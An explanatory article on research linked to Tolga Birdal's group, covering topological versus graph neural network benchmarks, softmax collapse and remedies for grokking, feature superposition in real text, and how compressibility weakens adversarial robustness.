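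Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that easy-to-use software and public data with real group relations are scarce. Topological networks need more time and memory than graph networks, and nobody has a systematic way to decide when the extra resources are worthwhile. A method built for one kind of structure may not work on another. The researchers also accept that a graph network with more layers, or a graph transformer, might sometimes do just as well. However, they cite theoretical work by Sanford and colleagues implying that existing transformers handle pairwise relations efficiently but not three-way ones.

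### Comparisons with graph networks

Early results favoured the topological approach. In *TopoBench* (2024), a framework for comparing the two approaches, higher-order networks scored best on 15 of 22 datasets and graph networks on six, with one tie. Some of the higher-order networks' leads were too small to mean much. On IMDB-MUL, a set of actors' collaboration networks, the best higher-order network scored 50.51% and the best graph network 50.13%, with standard deviations of about three and four points. But on nine datasets the higher-order lead was larger than one standard deviation.

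*No Triangulation Without Representation* (Schmidt, Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) objects that most TopoBench datasets are ordinary graphs converted into higher-order form. The study tests networks on shapes that are higher-order from the start. Bastian Rieck, a co-author of the position paper, jointly supervised it, so the criticism comes from within the field.

The task was to name a shape's type, such as a sphere or a torus (the surface of a ring), from a list of its pieces. The balanced two-dimensional set had 55,000 triangulated surfaces of 22 types, and the three-dimensional set had nine types.

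| Network | Kind | Accuracy on surfaces (%) | Accuracy on 3D shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Graph | 96.85 | 89.57 |
| RG-GCN | Graph | 92.30 | 89.82 |
| GCN | Graph | 89.55 | 89.83 |
| SCCNN | Higher-order | 87.93 | 82.69 |
| CWN | Higher-order | 71.10 | 84.60 |

The graph networks did best on both sets. This is stronger evidence against the need for a special kind of network than against the value of higher-order data, because Graphormer's best result on surfaces came from a graph with a separate point for every corner, edge and triangle, which preserves all the information in the original. The comparison also left out several newer higher-order networks that were too slow or had no public code, including the cellular transformer, from a paper Birdal co-wrote.

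A second test bears directly on the position paper's claim about dividing surfaces. Schmidt and colleagues refined the test shapes by adding points and splitting triangles, which leaves the type of shape unchanged. They compared the networks with a simple rule that uses the Euler characteristic,

$$\chi=V-E+F$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and triangles. It is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a torus. Putting a new point inside a triangle and joining it to the corners adds one corner, three edges and, on balance, two triangles, so $\chi$ stays the same.

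The rule alone gets about 68% of the surfaces right. Every network fell below that level after the mildest refinement and dropped to chance with further refinement, even though the training data had included shapes altered by similar local changes. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that both the graph and higher-order networks had probably learned patterns in particular triangulations rather than the underlying shapes. In practice, the networks they tested do not yet have the advantage that Papamarkou and colleagues describe.

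The largest comparison so far is more favourable to higher-order networks. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared competitors' implementations of 34 graph networks and 31 higher-order ones on the same artificial graphs. Average scores for assigning points to communities were close, at 42.4% for graph networks and 43.4% for higher-order ones. On counting triangles, the graph networks' average error was 1.85 times that of the higher-order networks.

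Triangle counting favours higher-order networks because some of them receive each triangle as a separate item. Several graph networks with extra structural inputs also beat the higher-order average. The scores depend partly on how well each competitor implemented and tuned a network, so they do not establish which design is best.

Two of the higher-order entries were versions of a design proposed in *Copresheaf Topological Neural Networks* by Hajij, Bastian and colleagues, including Birdal (2025). The design gives each item its own feature space and each link its own learned translation between those spaces. The paper presents it as a common framework for networks that work on images, point clouds, graphs and meshes.

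### Birdal's public statements

When he won the fellowship, Birdal told Imperial College London that it was "the first step of a long-term dream". He said he would train computer scientists with a grounding in deep mathematics, especially algebraic topology, and called the award great news for AI-driven science, vision systems and drug discovery.

The position paper discusses the understanding of neural networks more fully, although it has 22 authors and may not match Birdal's own views at every point. Papamarkou and colleagues call understanding deep learning "a remarkably difficult task" and suggest that controlling the topology of a network's training path, or of its internal representation of the data, may help explain why networks generalize. They cite Birdal's 2021 paper among the results that support this. They also note that researchers have hardly studied the fairness of topological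 networks, and propose extending existing fairness measures from pairs to larger groups.

CIRCLE Group states on its home page that intelligent systems need to be understood theoretically as much as they need to be useful in practice. The group is also linked to AI safety because a doctoral training centre in Safe and Trusted AI funds Prieto's PhD.

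## Grokking, rounding errors and overlapping features

Prieto, Birdal and two colleagues have studied an odd case of generalization called grokking. A network fits its training data but does no better than chance on new data for thousands of steps, then suddenly starts to predict the new data correctly.

The standard example is modular addition. The sum of two numbers modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. A typical experiment trains a network on 40% of them and tests it on the rest, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. The network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them, but it needs something like the general rule to answer the others.

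Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 and found that weight decay reliably brings it about. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which works much like a penalty on large weights. Several later explanations centered on weight decay. One was that a general rule needs smaller weights than a mass of memorized answers. But some networks grokked without weight decay if they had enough training data or used squared error as the loss, and it was unclear why others did not.

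### How rounding stops learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the failures to rounding errors. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Birdal, the last of the paper's four authors, shares senior authorship with Pedro Mediano.

For each possible answer $k$ the network produces an output $z_k$. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss depends on the probability of the right answer $y$:

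$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathcal L=-\log p_y$$

Once the network gets every training example right, it can lower this loss by scaling up all its outputs, without learning anything new. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network outputs 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. The loss is then 0.127. Doubling the outputs to 4 and 0 cuts the loss to 0.018 but doesn't change the network's answer.

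In many networks with $L$ layers and no added constants, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^L$. Prieto and his co-authors found that, after the network had fitted its training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. They argue that this scaling delays generalization because most of each step goes into making the outputs bigger.

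Eventually the outputs become too large for the computer's arithmetic. Standard software subtracts the largest output from all the others before it computes the softmax, so with two answers and an output gap of 17 the sum in the denominator is

$$1+e^{-17}\approx 1+0.000000041$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number above 1 that a computer can store is $1+2^{-23}$, or about 1.00000012. In softmax collapse, the computer rounds to the nearest number it can store, which is 1, so the computed loss is $\log 1$, or exactly zero.

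The slope, or gradient, of the loss is $p_y-1$ for the right answer's output and $p_k$ for a wrong one. At a gap of 17 these should be about $-4.1\times10^{-8}$ and $+4.1\times10^{-8}$. The computer gets exactly zero for the right answer but keeps the small positive value for the wrong one, because it never has to add that value to 1. Training can therefore still lower the outputs for wrong answers but no longer raises the output for the right one. To check that this was enough to stop learning, Prieto and his co-authors removed the right answer's gradient from step 6,000 onwards in a network that had been generalizing normally, and its progress stopped.

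They put the rounding threshold slightly too low. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives it for arithmetic that rounds to the nearest number. Define the margin as

$$m=z_y-\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}$$

which with two answers is just the output gap. Collapse begins when $m$ exceeds $b\ln2$, where $b$ is the number of significant binary digits. That gives 16.636 for 32-bit numbers ($b=24$), 36.737 for 64-bit numbers and only 5.545 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. The cutoff in the 2025 paper corresponds to a gap of about 15.9 in 32 bits. The correction makes no difference to the argument.

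### Two remedies

The 2025 experiments used two models, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and a one-layer transformer, mostly without weight decay. Prieto and his co-authors trained the first on modular addition, using 40, 60 or 70% of the pairs. With 40%, collapse came before the network had made any progress, even in 64-bit arithmetic. With more training data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit and earliest in 16-bit.

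Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

$$\text{StableMax}(z_k)=\frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)},\qquad s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0\end{cases}$$

Outputs of 17 and 0 now give probabilities of 18/19 and 1/19, which are far from the rounding threshold. With StableMax, the network trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without any regularization. So did networks on other standard tasks, including sparse parity, where the network must tell whether a few chosen positions in a long string contain an odd or even number of ones. The weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights, grew substantially during these runs, so grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. The runs are weaker evidence about the role of rounding, because StableMax also changes the loss the network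 minimizes.

The second remedy, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), goes after the scaling itself. It removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\nabla\mathcal L-\frac{\theta_t^\top\nabla\mathcal L}{\theta_t^\top\theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

If the weights are $(2,0)$ and the gradient is $(-5,1)$, ⊥Grad keeps only $(0,1)$. The discarded part would only have increased the first weight. With ⊥Grad, the long delay disappeared. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 got every test pair right within 400 steps, and on addition ⊥Grad was faster than the best weight decay setting.

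On this account, weight decay works in a similar but slower way. It pulls the weights back along the line on which they are growing, but they keep growing until the penalty for larger weights exceeds the fall in the loss. Stronger decay should therefore shorten the delay before grokking, as it did in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), where a small network grokked after 10,100 steps with a decay setting of 0.01, 4,500 with 0.03 and 2,300 with 0.1. At 0.3 and above, the weights shrank almost to nothing and the network never beat chance.

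The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorize. In the usual set-up, each of the two numbers has 113 inputs, one for each possible value. When Prieto and his co-authors replaced these with random 14-digit binary codes, training and test accuracy rose together, so the same sums no longer produced grokking.

### Tests and corrections in 2026

Larger weights usually produce larger outputs, so it is hard to tell which delays grokking. Truong (2026) separated the two in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* by holding the weight norm fixed and dividing the outputs by a constant before computing the loss. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Restoring the outputs to their original size while keeping the norm high removed 83% of the extra delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time needed to memorize the training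 pairs hardly changed.

This is good evidence for the first half of the 2025 account, that growing outputs cause the delay, at least with cross-entropy. With squared error, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their targets, a larger norm still slowed grokking, but not through the size of the outputs.

One of Truong's checks fits poorly with the second half. With the norm 25% above its baseline, a 32-bit run in which 31% of the training examples had collapsed grokked after about 25,000 steps, while the same run in 64 bits had not grokked after 60,000. The rounding error sped grokking up in this case, though this is a single extreme setting and Truong treats the early success as spurious.

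Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, propose a way collapse could help. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the right and wrong answers add up to zero. After collapse, only the wrong answers' gradients remain, and the imbalance pushes the last layer's weights steadily in one direction. The network's internal values grow with them until the margin of some examples falls back below the threshold and their right-answer gradients return. The Adam optimizer divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which by then is tiny, so the network takes a very large step and the loss rises sharply.

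Researchers had already seen these spikes and named them slingshots. Prieto and his co-authors suspected a link with collapse but did not determine the cause. Liu and his co-authors made the spikes disappear by computing only the loss in 64 bits. In their modular division experiment, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Collapse therefore does not always end learning for good, contrary to what the 2025 paper's abstract suggests, although escaping it through these spikes is very slow.

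At Google DeepMind, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, treated collapse as a software bug. They rewrote the slope for the right answer:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are mathematically equal, but at $m=17$, 32-bit arithmetic gives zero for the left side and about $-4.1\times10^{-8}$ for the right. The fix doesn't change the loss function, so it is a cleaner test of rounding than StableMax.

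Without weight decay, a network learning $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy with the standard code, then hit the threshold and fell to 23%. With the fix, it kept improving to 85%. The effect was smaller for addition modulo 31 with weight decay, where average test accuracy in 32 bits was 94.3% with the standard code, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the fix. These results confirm that rounding errors harm grokking. But the comparisons of test accuracy on modular addition all used weight decay, so they don't show whether accurate rounding alone would let the network that stayed at chance in 2025 generalize.

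Barron and colleagues also worked out when a network reaches the threshold. With weight decay and Adam, the margin levels off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. The choice of $\epsilon$ can determine whether collapse happens, because the default of $10^{-8}$ gives 18.4, above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, while $10^{-7}$ gives 16.1, just below it.

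Maaz found that the published code for the fix returned invalid gradients for extremely large output gaps and for the kind of masked inputs that language models use, and repaired it by rearranging one step. Barron and his co-authors corrected their paper, blaming an "over-eager agent" that had simplified the code for publication, and said their experiments had used a correct version.

### Larger networks

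Prieto and his co-authors also tried both remedies on ordinary tasks, using ResNet18 for images and GPT-2 Small for text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For text, the network counts as right if the correct answer is among its top five guesses.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 87.17 | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax | 87.01 | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
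| ⊥Grad | 87.22 | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

StableMax and ⊥Grad are useful for testing an explanation of grokking, which is what they were designed to do. Apart from ⊥Grad's gain of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, these results give little reason to use either method more generally, and StableMax loses almost nine points on text.

Collapse does occur in larger networks. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens (words and parts of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. These were mostly very predictable, such as the "org" in "example.org". The model's outputs were larger when the loss was computed in 64 bits. After 100,000 steps its average output was 498, compared with 183 in 32 bits, perhaps because the rounding error had been holding back growth from another source. Barron and colleagues say that margins as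 extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The 2025 explanation is well supported for small networks that keep training long after they have fitted their data, but nobody has shown that collapse does much harm in a large language model.

### Features that overlap

Prieto and Birdal have also studied how networks store what they learn. A layer that holds 1,000 numbers has room for 1,000 features, such as "this text mentions December", if each feature gets a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks seem to store many more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

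Most earlier work used artificial features that occur rarely and independently of one another. Interference is then just noise, and a network does best to keep it small and filter out the remainder. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text, in which some words tend to appear together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained a small network to squeeze this list into far fewer numbers and then restore it. The restored value for word $i$ is

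$$\hat f_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j+b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, $w_i$ is its direction, $b_i$ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference.

Suppose two words always appear together and the network has only one number in which to store both. It can give each word a weight of $1/\sqrt2$. When both are present, each gets ½ from itself and ½ from the other, so the network restores both perfectly. If only one were present, both would come out as ½, so the method is reliable only to the extent that the words appear together.

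The trained networks used this kind of help. "December" helped restore "Christmas", and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages containing it. ReLU and a negative constant suppressed false alarms when similar words appeared without "Beatles". The months formed a circle, a pattern other researchers had found in real language models, because neighbouring months occur together more often in the text. Sharing directions also takes smaller weights, so weight decay encourages it. Clusters of related words faded as the layer grew from 200 numbers to 800, then returned when the researchers added weight decay.

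*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that networks short of space tend to represent correlated features so that they interfere in helpful (positive) rather than negative ways. The newer work shows how this interference behaves with the many overlapping correlations of real text.

It also explains circles that don't come from correlation. Networks that learn modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle, even though all pairs of numbers appear together equally often. The networks use sines and cosines to compute the answer, and plotting those values gives a circle. Prieto and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the directions encoding these values in the number representations, and to 3% when they removed them. A circle inside a network can therefore reflect either the data or the computation, and its shape alone doesn't show which.

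The test network is much simpler than a language model, and it uses the same weights to compress and restore its input. The researchers can't fully explain mathematically when a network will exploit interference and when it will filter interference out. In the March 2026 version, Birdal is fourth of five authors and joint senior author with Mediano. CIRCLE Group lists what appears to be the same work among its ICLR 2026 papers, under an earlier title and with Birdal as last author.

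### Compression and robustness

Birdal is the last of four authors on another ICLR 2026 paper, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that compressibility tends to undermine a network's adversarial robustness. A network is compressible in this sense if a few neurons or directions in each layer account for most of the layer's output, so that engineers can delete the rest. It is adversarially robust if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer.

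For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and width $h$, they show that

$$\lVert W\rVert_2\le\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

The left side is the most the layer can stretch any change in its input. On the right, $k$ is the number of dominant directions, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the total strength outside them, $\beta$ measures how unequal they are, and $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the weights. A layer of width 100 and overall size 1 shrinks every change to a tenth of its size if all 100 directions are equally strong. If one direction has all the strength, a change along it passes through at full size.

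The formula gives exactly 0.1 in the first case but 10 in the second, where the true value is 1. It is an upper limit and can be very loose for highly compressible layers, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments. Barsbey and his co-authors made image classifiers more compressible in several ways, and robustness fell in simple networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Training on attacked images made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over when they reused a trained network for a new task.

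Compressible networks did keep more of their accuracy and robustness after heavy pruning, which deletes whole neurons or filters. Barsbey and colleagues therefore recommend combining moderate pruning with other methods, such as storing each weight with fewer digits. Their theory does not yet cover those other methods or establish the net effect of a practical compression scheme. Such a scheme may concentrate a network's strength in a few directions but also shrink its weights, and smaller weights make a network harder to fool. Earlier studies disagree on the overall effect, and some found sparser networks more robust.
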